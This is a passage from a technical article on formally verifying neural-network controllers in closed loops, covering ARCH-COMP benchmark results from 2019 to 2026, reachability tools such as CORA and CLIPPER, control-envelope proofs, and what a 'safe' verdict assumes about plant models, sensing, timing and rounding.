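Work on Verisig continues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) extends it to controllers that have no neural network. At each control period, such a controller plans several commands ahead, improves the plan with a few steps of gradient descent, and applies the first command. Gradient descent is also the usual way to train a network, but here it changes only the planned commands. Le and colleagues treat these commands as extra states and each gradient step as a jump, much as the first Verisig treated a network's layers.

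These extra states made shrink wrapping harder. Le and colleagues write that the plain box used in Verisig 2.0 helps only when there are few states, and they wrap the plant's states and the planned commands separately. Their simulated drone has six states and eight planned commands, and its controller takes five gradient steps per control period. Computing the drone's reachable sets over 5 simulated seconds took 71 minutes, starting from a square 0.02 millimetres wide. A pole balanced on a cart, with four states, six planned commands and eight gradient steps, took almost five and a half hours. A racing-car controller with 21 rays and 64 neurons per layer has 5,633 weights, far more than the number of planned commands in either example.

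## What has been verified: benchmark results from 2019 to 2026

In most of the comparisons above, the developers of one tool chose the problems and ran their rivals' software. Since 2019, developers have agreed on a shared set of problems for a yearly friendly competition at the ARCH workshop. The competition does not rank the tools, but its reports show which closed loops at least one tool has verified, how long verification took and which problems no tool could solve.

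### Which tools took part

The first edition, described in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), had three tools and five problems. The number of problems had risen to ten by 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, 2022) and was the same in 2023 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, 2023). The 2024 edition had 12 problems, and the 2025 edition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025) and the 2026 edition reused them.

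| Year | Tools | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig | 5 |
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 |
| 2024 | Included CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 |

The bylines of the 2020 and 2021 reports indicate which tools probably entered. Developers of NNV, ReachNN\*, OVERT and VenMAS co-wrote the 2020 report, and developers of JuliaReach, NNV and Verisig co-wrote the 2021 report. Verisig therefore seems to have taken part for the last time in 2021. NNV last took part in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues give no reason for either absence, and the 2026 report's first three authors are still from Vanderbilt, NNV's home university.

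In its last year, NNV settled 15 cases and returned "unknown" on the rest. It verified cruise control in 27 seconds. It also verified all three controllers for the cart with a rotating weight, a kind of problem on which it had returned "unknown" in Verisig 2.0's comparison. But it often had to split the initial set into many pieces, such as 384 and 768 for two of the cart controllers and 1,400 for a pendulum with only two states.

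### How the four tools of 2026 work

CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes that also allow powers and products of their variables. The sigmoid neuron worked out earlier had the output 0.8176 + 0.0746a − 0.0118a² ± 0.0008. As a polynomial zonotope, this becomes

0.8176 + 0.0746a − 0.0118a² + 0.0008b,

where a is still the variable that describes the starting state, and b is a new variable between −1 and 1 that carries the error. CORA uses such sets for both the network and the plant, and can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons.

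CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, bounds the network's output between two linear functions of its input. It uses Flow\* to enclose the plant's motion in Taylor models and combines these models symbolically with the linear bounds. If the result is too loose, it splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel.

The small loop from the first section shows how the linear bounds work. For a ReLU whose input x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.25. The lower line can be αx for any α from 0 to 1, since none of these lines rises above the ReLU. The bound on the next state is 0.475 with α = 0.5, the same as with parallelograms, and 0.35 with α = 1, which is exact. CROWN-Reach's network analysis includes α-CROWN, which searches for good values of α by gradient descent.

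JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between the two. For each problem, its developers choose the precision and how to split the initial set.

immrax, from Georgia Tech, builds a second system, called an embedding system, whose states are the bounds of the set. One simulated trajectory of this system then encloses all trajectories of the original. In its simplest form the sets are boxes, and a newer version uses other sets with flat sides. The method is extremely fast, but immrax does not hold the command constant between control periods. It assumes that the network responds continuously.

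### The results of 2026

In the table, V means verified, F falsified and U unknown, followed by the time in seconds. A dash means the team reported no result. The number of control steps is in brackets after the horizon. Some network sizes come from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which used most of the same problems.

| Problem | Plant states | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
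|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.12 | V 0.5 |
| Cart, stay in box | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 s (20) | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | – | V 66 |
| Cart, reach goal, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.04 | V 0.15 |
| Cart, reach goal, tanh output | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.04 | V 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | – | V 7.1 |
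| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 1 s (20) | V 4.1 | V 0.6 | F 0.03 | V 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | not stated | 1 s (20) | U 5.6 | V 67 | – | V 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | not stated | 0.4 s (20) | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | – | F 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 2 s (20) | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | – | F 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s (30) | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | disputed 0.9 | V 7.2 |
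| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | V 33 | V 3,466 | – | U |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | U 95 | – | – | U |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | V 412 | V 135 | – | U |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | V 2.3 | V 22 | V 33 | V 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 10 s (500) | V 227, smaller initial set | U 6.5 | – | – |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | nine networks, 5 × 20 | 10 s (10) | 3 V, 5 F | 3 V, 5 F | – | 2 V, 2 F |

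(CROWN-Reach's CartPole result appears in the report under the name "Balancing".)

All the tools ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The run times are still only roughly comparable, because the tools use different programming languages and their developers tune them for each problem.

The verified, falsified and unknown cases were nearly the same as in 2025, and the main change was in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, which cut the time for the "less robust" double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

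### Cruise control and the airplane

All four tools verified cruise control in about three seconds or less. The problem resembles the version that NNV proved safe in 2019, which had gentle braking and a gap of at least 79 metres, rather than the harder version in which NNV found violations in 2020.

The airplane has twice as many states, but three tools showed in under seven seconds that it is unsafe. Its controller must keep the sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 for two seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every uncertain state, and the sideways position left its range within seven control periods. One trajectory that violates a requirement is enough to falsify it, so falsification can be fast even for a large plant. CORA and JuliaReach also confirmed the violation with set-based analysis.

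In the double pendulum benchmark, the tools verified a controller called "less robust" and falsified one called "more robust", but these verdicts do not show which controller is better because the requirements differed. The "less robust" controller had to keep every state between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The "more robust" one had to keep every state between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, from starting values as high as 1.3.

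### The quadrotor

The quadrotor also has 12 states, but here the tools had to prove that the controller meets its specification. The three positions and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, over a horizon of five seconds.

CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds because it had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the initial set's six ranges was a hundredth of its original width, and covering the full set would take a trillion pieces of that size.

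The drone is the largest plant in the 2026 competition for which any tool proved a requirement, but only half of its states were uncertain at the start. Its angles and rotation rates all began at exactly zero.

### VerticalCAS: some cases no network could pass

VerticalCAS is a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks and selects one based on the previous advisory. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for the next ten seconds, whichever allowed acceleration the pilot chooses.

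The competition simplified this requirement for tools that could not efficiently consider every choice. In one version the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the other the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. Each version has four initial rates of descent, for eight cases in total. CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same results on all eight, and JuliaReach matched them on the four it was run on.

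| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| 25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

The two faster descents fail whatever advisories the networks issue. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up at this rate is 108.9 feet above the intruder after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which violates the requirement. If it starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second, it is 93.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. Four of the five falsified cases are therefore not evidence about the quality of the networks.

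A violation here does not mean that the aircraft nearly collide, because a near collision also requires a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet. The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and about 15 seconds remain when the ten steps end.

### CartPole and spacecraft docking

In CartPole, a controller moves a cart to balance a pole. Between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rotation rate must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The network runs every 0.02 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 control steps, ten times as many as in any other problem. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the over-approximations grow too much.

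No tool has verified the full CartPole problem. CORA's table marks it as verified, with an asterisk, but the proof covers an initial set 40 percent as wide as the original in each of the four dimensions, or 2.6 percent of the original volume.

The docking problem also remains open, although its plant is linear and has only four states. A spacecraft approaching another one must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

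speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and metres per second. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, the only one of its kind in the competition. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set also "explodes over time", even though the simulations look stable.

The starting states leave little room for error too. Both position coordinates can start at 70 metres and both velocity components at a magnitude of 0.28 metres per second. The speed is then 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation crosses it. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of initial velocities, which lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198 metres per second.

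### Two ways to train the same network

The navigation problem tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The problem has two alternative controller networks of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states, and the other with set-based training.

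Set-based training represents an uncertain state as a set of states around it, passes the whole set through the network and updates the weights based on the result. This can favour weights that give similar commands in nearby states. A network with such weights also tends to produce smaller sets of commands during verification, so the over-approximation grows less. Researchers first used the method in supervised learning, where a network learns from given answers, and later in reinforcement learning.

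CORA verified the network with set-based training in 2.3 seconds. For the ordinary network, it took 412 seconds and had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the network with set-based training and 640 for the ordinary one. JuliaReach could verify only the network with set-based training, and the same was true of NNV in 2025.

Tools other than CORA also benefited from this kind of training, although CORA's developers helped invent it and it might be expected to suit their own sets particularly well. The evidence is limited to a single pair of networks. Sasaki and colleagues also do not report how well the two controllers perform apart from the requirement, so it is unknown whether the controller that is easier to verify performs worse.

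### immrax and the continuous controller

On the single pendulum, immrax gave the opposite result from the other three tools. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops. The pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. The controller meets this requirement when each command is held for 0.05 seconds, but not when feedback is continuous, because from one corner of the initial set the pendulum then enters the safe range too late.

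The result for attitude control, where the controller must keep a rotating body out of a set of unsafe states, is harder to interpret. The results table for immrax marks the problem as falsified, but according to the accompanying text, immrax verified it. The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contains the same contradiction. Both reports also cite attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changed the outcome, which would be true only if the table is right.

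The problem description may have caused the confusion. It says that the body should not reach the unsafe set, and then that the aim is to show that this requirement "does not hold". The competition's requirements are still in plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format for stating them formally.

### How large the verified systems are

The networks in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane's controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6), and it does not meet its requirement. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools that verify a network without the system it controls can handle some much larger networks.

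The size of the initial set matters as much as the size of the network. The unicycle controller has 500 neurons, but its proof covers starting positions in a square 0.05 wide, with the heading and speed each known to within 0.01. For attitude control, each of the six states starts in a range 0.01 wide. Proofs for much larger initial sets would often need many more pieces, as the quadrotor shows.

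### CLIPPER: splitting the plant as well as the network

CLIPPER, a Stanford tool that appeared after the 2026 competition, is designed to apply the methods for large networks to the whole loop. It unrolls the loop into one graph whose nodes include both the neurons and the plant's nonlinear functions. It then puts linear bounds on every node and passes them through the graph, which can preserve the relations between states at different times.

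For each function in the plant, CLIPPER starts with lower and upper bounds at the points of a grid, chosen so that the function lies between the straight lines joining the lower bounds and those joining the upper bounds. For x² on the interval from 0 to 1, with grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the upper bounds can be the exact values 0, 0.25 and 1, and the lower bounds can be those values minus 0.0625.

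CLIPPER next replaces these bent lines with one straight line below and one above. For any slope, it shifts the lines until they clear all the grid bounds. With a slope of 1, this gives

x − 0.3125 ≤ x² ≤ x,

so the gap is 0.3125. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0.5 and uses slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 for the halves, the gap in each half falls to 0.0625.

When a proof fails, CLIPPER can split the range of a state at any time step, which tightens every function that uses that state. It can also split a neuron's input range. It picks the split that it estimates would improve the bound most. On the competition problems, this was always a state split. Most of the error came from the plant, and in the first pass over the unicycle problem only 7 neurons could change sign.

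Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 cases from nine of the competition's problems, leaving out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and CartPole. They replaced each plant with a discrete-time version that assumes a constant rate of change over each control period. The requirement was false, or appeared to be, in four of the 12 cases, including the airplane, which already fails in continuous time. For these four, they compared how quickly and tightly each tool enclosed the reachable set. The table shows the other eight, with times in seconds.

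| Problem, in discrete time | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | no proof |
| Cart, stay in box | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | no proof |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | no proof | no proof |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | no proof | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, standard training | 865.1 | 265.1 | no proof | no proof |
| Navigation, set-based training | 105.5 | 7.4 | no proof | no proof |
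| Quadrotor | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 cases and CORA solved eight. These totals include the false requirements, for which "solving" means only computing a set. CLIPPER proved six requirements and CORA five, and CORA was faster on three of the five that both proved. The team says this is probably because CLIPPER outputs its sets as boxes, which fit badly when the set rotates.

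The results for CROWN-Reach are weak evidence of how well the original tool performs. It had no discrete-time mode, so CLIPPER's developers changed its source code. Besides the quadrotor, the modified version failed on five problems that the original had verified in continuous time in the 2026 competition.

The discrete-time plants can also behave very differently from the continuous-time plants they approximate. Without control input, the cart on its spring oscillates with constant amplitude. In the discrete version, which uses steps of 0.5 seconds, the amplitude grows by 12 percent per step and triples over ten steps. This helps explain why both "reach goal" requirements for the cart appear false in this study, although all four tools verified them in continuous time.

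The proofs in the table for the "stay in box" problem are impossible with the printed time step of one second. The position x₁ starts between 0.6 and 0.7, and the velocity x₂ between −0.7 and −0.6. In each step, the new position is x₁ + x₂ and the new velocity is x₂ − x₁, plus a control effect of at most 0.1 in size. After three steps, the position is 2(x₂ − x₁), calculated from the initial values, give or take 0.3. This is at most −2.1, so every trajectory leaves the box, which ends at −2. Either the experiments used a different step from the printed one, or the tools that reported a proof were wrong.

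CLIPPER was also tested on a much larger controller, which brakes a car using camera images. A neural network that generates images stands in for the camera, so the tool has to analyse both networks together. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe and left 2,752 open. It can prove some cells safe without any network analysis, because the car is safe there even if the controller never brakes.

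### Polynomials that fit a whole range

Another recent proposal changes the polynomials that many tools use in place of nonlinear functions. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the middle of a range and gets worse towards the ends. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that raising the polynomial's degree no longer helps once the range exceeds a certain width.

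A sigmoid becomes infinite at the complex numbers πi and −πi, so its Taylor series around a real number m converges only up to a distance of √(m² + π²). Around zero, this limit is about 3.14. The neuron in the earlier example had inputs within 0.5 of 1.5, far inside the limit of 3.48, so a Taylor polynomial worked well. If the sigmoid is ten times as steep, the limit around zero falls to 0.31.

Chebyshev polynomials spread the error over the whole interval and have no such limit. Xie and Alanwar illustrate the difference with 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

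They report that the change turned some closed-loop results from "unknown" into proofs. The proofs are for discrete-time models. The method makes no difference when all the functions in the loop are already polynomials. It should help most with steep sigmoids, such as those that switch smoothly between several controllers, and with sets that are already wide.

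## What a "safe" verdict guarantees

Every safety proof described so far has the same logical form. Let X₀ be the set of initial states, H the horizon and U the set of unsafe states. A "safe" verdict then means:

*If the plant follows its model, the sensors and the timing behave as modelled, the computer calculates what the tool analysed, and the network has the weights the tool analysed, then for every initial state in X₀ and every time t from 0 to H, the state x(t) lies outside U.*

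A "safe" verdict is conditional, so it guarantees nothing when one of its conditions fails. The real-world crashes of verified racing-car controllers therefore did not contradict their proofs. The next section covers the separate questions raised by the condition on the weights.

### The horizon

A proof that cruise control is safe for 5 seconds does not show that the rest of the drive is safe, and growing over-approximations often prevent a proof for a much longer period. The small loop was safe forever because its states returned to the initial set, but for larger loops the computed sets are often too loose to show that the states return.

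Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove safety without computing reachable sets. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which commands are allowed in each state, usually many. An engineer first proves that the plant stays safe forever under any controller that keeps to the envelope. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete steps with differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it. A second program then checks that the network always chooses a command the envelope allows.

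In their running example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let d be the distance between them, c the speed at which the gap is closing and B the strongest braking. Under full braking the gap shrinks by a further c²/(2B), so the car can still avoid a collision if

d > 0 and c² ≤ 2Bd.

This condition is the invariant, meaning that it stays true if it is true at the start. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed only if the invariant will still be true when the controller next runs, at most T seconds later:

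c² < 2B(d − Tc).

The group used B = 100 and T = 0.1. If the gap is closing at 30, full braking takes up 4.5 units of distance. At d = 8, holding the speed for 0.1 seconds leaves a distance of 5, so the envelope allows it. At d = 7 it would leave only 4, so the car has to slow down. (If the units are metres and seconds, B is about ten times gravity, so these numbers do not describe a real car.)

The remaining step is to check, for the network alone, that the envelope allows its command for every d and c that satisfy the invariant. The proof about the plant links this property to collisions, whereas the open-loop properties of ACAS Xu had no proven link to them. If the property holds, a car that starts inside the invariant is still inside it at the next decision, and therefore at every later one.

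The property contains squares and products, which most network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool called N3V. It adds linear bounds for the nonlinear terms, passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and checks each apparent violation with an exact solver. The exact check is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each region the solver examines.

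Analyzing each cruise-control network, with up to 256 neurons, took 47 to 300 seconds. The larger network chose a forbidden command for about 3 percent of its inputs, and some of these commands led to crashes. After two rounds of further training, with some runs starting in the failing regions, it kept to the envelope everywhere except in a small region at distances below 0.08. A separate emergency brake must cover that region, so the unlimited guarantee holds only for the network and the brake together.

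The group also analysed eight VerticalCAS networks, with 270 neurons each, for an intruder in level flight. The two networks that run after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed. N3V took 2 to 83 minutes to find a first violation in each, and 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list all the failing regions. In one case, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

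The two successful networks do not make the whole system safe, because the system can switch from them to one of the six that failed. The analysis also did not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". With a climbing or descending intruder, even the two successful networks had violations.

In a third case study, a neural network steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The trained network flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but a 4.1-hour analysis with N3V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the network's input range. Training and testing had both used uniformly random turbulence, in which the dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occur.

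For comparison, the group ran four reachability tools on cruise control, using 0.009 percent of the states that N3V had covered. NNV proved safety for 0.1 seconds, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown" in every configuration tried. But unlike those tools, VerSAILLE needs an envelope already proved safe as well as a plant model. In this example, its unlimited-horizon guarantee also relies on the strong assumption that the car ahead never changes speed.

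### Why no algorithm can settle every case

The undecidability result for ReLU controllers mentioned earlier depends on an unlimited horizon. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* proves it by building a network that executes a computer program, while the plant only returns the network's output as the next state. The program has two whole-number counters, and each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

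The network's three inputs are the current line number and the two counters. Its three outputs are their values after one instruction. ReLUs can recognise the current line, because for whole numbers p and n the sum

ReLU(p − n + 1) − 2ReLU(p − n) + ReLU(p − n − 1)

is 1 if p = n and 0 otherwise. The network can therefore carry out the right instruction and leave everything else unchanged. Each turn of the loop executes one instruction, and the loop reaches the target set exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that settled every reachability question would therefore also settle whether every program stops, which is impossible. Six hidden layers are enough for this construction, or one if the network has more inputs.

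Tools with a bounded horizon are consistent with this result because they check only what happens within that horizon. Similarly, running a program for 50 steps shows whether it stops within 50 steps, but if it hasn't stopped by then, it might still stop at step 51.

VerSAILLE does not contradict it either. Once someone supplies an invariant, the method only has to check a single step, which is decidable for networks made of polynomial pieces. If the check fails, the loop may still be safe, and another invariant might work. Searching through all polynomial invariants can't succeed for every safe loop, because running such a search alongside a step-by-step simulation would then settle every case in the construction above.

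### The plant model

In NNV's cruise-control study, a loop proved safe without friction had violations when friction was included, which suggests how much a verdict can depend on the plant model. One remedy is to prove safety for a range of plants. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for a published highway-driving exercise. The car ahead may accelerate or brake at any time within its physical limits, and the controlled car's braking may vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum.

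The wider the range, the more conservative the controller has to be. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second. The controlled car is guaranteed to brake at only 4 metres per second squared, while the car ahead might brake at 8. The controlled car then needs 112.5 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 56.25, so the gap has to exceed 56.25 metres even before allowing for reaction time. If both cars were certain to brake at 8, this part of the gap would be zero.

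The simulator supplied with the exercise did not follow the exercise's written specification, in which "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues point out that their guarantees therefore apply to the specification but not to that setting.

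They trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly. Verification took 3.6 hours and showed that this network was unsafe too, with 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment. For the network check, they also assumed that each car further ahead drives faster than the one behind it, so a successful proof would have depended on that assumption too.

### Sensing

Most of the proofs in the benchmark competition assume that the network receives the exact state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead gives the controller the state plus an error that can take any value within a bound and change at every moment.

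Their method uses l(x), the signed distance from state x to the failure set, which is negative inside the set. It computes V(x), the smallest value of l that the system reaches within the horizon if it starts from x and the errors are as harmful as possible. The system is safe from x if V(x) is positive. V equals l at the end of the horizon, and a solver computes V backwards in time from there on a grid of states. For a neural network controller, another program first bounds the commands that the network might give at each state for any allowed error. The solver then assumes the most harmful command within those bounds.

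In one case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula is used to set the steering from those estimates. Lin and colleagues set bounds on the network's errors using test images made in a flight simulator. They could verify the controller from the chosen starting state when the bounds covered 99.68 percent of the observed errors. When the bounds covered 99.7 percent, the same controller was unsafe, although other settings of the formula still worked.

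If the camera delivered ten images a second with independent errors, the remaining 0.32 percent would give about a 47 percent chance that at least one error in 20 seconds exceeded the bounds. The proof does not cover a run with such an error. The run need not end in failure, though, because the proof allows for the worst error within the bounds at every moment, and a single larger error may do less harm than that.

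In the other case study, a neural network steers a lunar rover in the dark. The possible position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely keep its headlights off, starting from each state. They also simulated the controller that the network imitates, with 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid point, but these simulations missed many of the unsafe states.

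They compared their method with NNV 2.0 on a simpler version with one obstacle. NNV's estimate of the unsafe states was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, partly because they enclosed the set in a box after each step. But their method uses a grid, and 100 points per dimension makes a million points for the rover's three states and would make 10²⁴ for the 12 states of the competition's quadrotor. The grid solution is also approximate, so a strict proof would need a bound on its numerical error.

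### Timing

A controller that runs more often can usually react better, but it is harder to verify. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* demonstrates this on a similar taxiing aircraft, with a generative network in place of the camera. The method divides the states into 16,384 cells and computes which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell in one step. The table shows the share of the state space from which the method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

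| Commands per second | Share of states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |

The remaining states may be safe or unsafe; the analysis could not determine which. The fall to zero comes from errors that accumulate at every step. If the cells span a 20-metre runway, each is about 16 centimetres wide. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second can travel at most 5 centimetres in a step of a hundredth of a second. But the analysis records only which cell the aircraft is in, so it may have to allow the aircraft to move to the next cell at every step, much faster than it can actually travel.

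For continuous control, the method replaces the network in each region with a linear formula plus a margin for error. Because the formula acts throughout a step, the analysis does not have to stop at every command. However, the proof depends on the network staying within the margin. Two network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80 percent of the cells, so the 84 percent figure is not yet fully proven.

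Real controllers do not update their commands continuously. They hold each command until the next decision, and on the competition's pendulum, continuous and held commands led to different verdicts. Real control periods are also not perfectly regular, but the envelope proofs allow for this because T is only the longest permitted gap between decisions.

### Arithmetic

A tool may analyse the network with exact real numbers, but the computer in the vehicle rounds them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that some control envelopes cannot tolerate any rounding.

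The simplest example is a robot that can only drive towards a wall. At distance p, it may choose any speed v ≥ 0 such that p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic it never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only permitted speed is zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because repeated small errors can still carry the robot to the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can back away to compensate.

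The cruise-control envelope from 2024 has the same weakness. At the edge of its invariant, where c² = 2Bd, only braking at the full rate B prevents a collision. The group had to revise the envelope before it could prove anything about a real implementation.

Teuber and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a "good Demon", who chooses the commands, and a "bad Angel", who adds errors of up to δ and controls the environment. An envelope is robust if the Demon can always keep the system safe. The Demon can do this if every state in the invariant has at least one command that remains allowed after any such error. The test for the network is then stricter, because its own command must remain allowed after any such error.

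If the controller passes, a program called Daisy writes code for it and ensures that the rounding error stays below δ. The code uses fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of binary digits after the point.

| Network | Check in exact arithmetic | Check with errors | Writing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2.0 hours |
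| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The group concludes that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead, but the first check took 4.6 times as long.

The last three networks choose from a list of actions. Near the boundary between two actions, any rounding error can change the choice, so no precision is high enough to prevent this everywhere. The proof must therefore show that whichever action the rounded network chooses near a boundary is safe.

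### Trusting the tool, and reading "unknown"

A "safe" verdict proves the implication only if the software is correct. The theorem behind VerSAILLE assumes a sound network verifier, and N3V relies on three other programs. A bug in any of them could produce a false "safe". A reported violation is easier to check, because an engineer can replay it on the original system.

A verifier without bugs can also give a misleading "safe" verdict if it is asked the wrong question. Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV to prove that the cruise-control loop never leaves its invariant. NNV could not represent the invariant's curved edge, so they left out the states close to it, where unsafe commands were most likely. With one choice of settings, they could then "verify" even the original network, which was known to cause crashes.

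An "unknown" verdict can result from a loose over-approximation, a timeout or the solver giving up, and it does not indicate whether the system is safe. In the cruise-control study, the general-purpose solver Z3 returned "unknown" for both the network that crashed and its retrained successor, while N3V found violations in the first and verified the second outside the small region left to the emergency brake.

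## Why the weights are held fixed

Engineers can loosen most of the conditions on a "safe" verdict by giving the tool a range instead of a single value. Prebet and colleagues did this for a car's braking, Lin and colleagues for sensor errors, and Teuber and colleagues for rounding. In principle a range works for the weights too, but a controller has hundreds or thousands of them, and each multiplies a quantity that is already uncertain. If the controller learns in operation, the proof also has to cover the rule that changes the weights.

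### Where the weights enter the calculation

Tran and colleagues multiply a star's centre and vectors by the weights, and Ivanov and colleagues write the weights into the jumps between modes.

In a Taylor model, the weights multiply the coefficients. For example, if the sigmoid neuron worked out earlier feeds the next neuron through a weight of 2, its linear term 0.0746a becomes 0.1492a.

All three calculations multiply an uncertain quantity by a known number, so a star set remains a star set and a polynomial keeps its degree.

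### One weight with a range

Suppose the weight in the small loop is uncertain. The state is x = 0.5a as before, and the weight is w = 0.5 + 0.1b, where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The command is

u = −wx = −0.25a − 0.05ab,

and the next state is 0.35a − 0.05ab.

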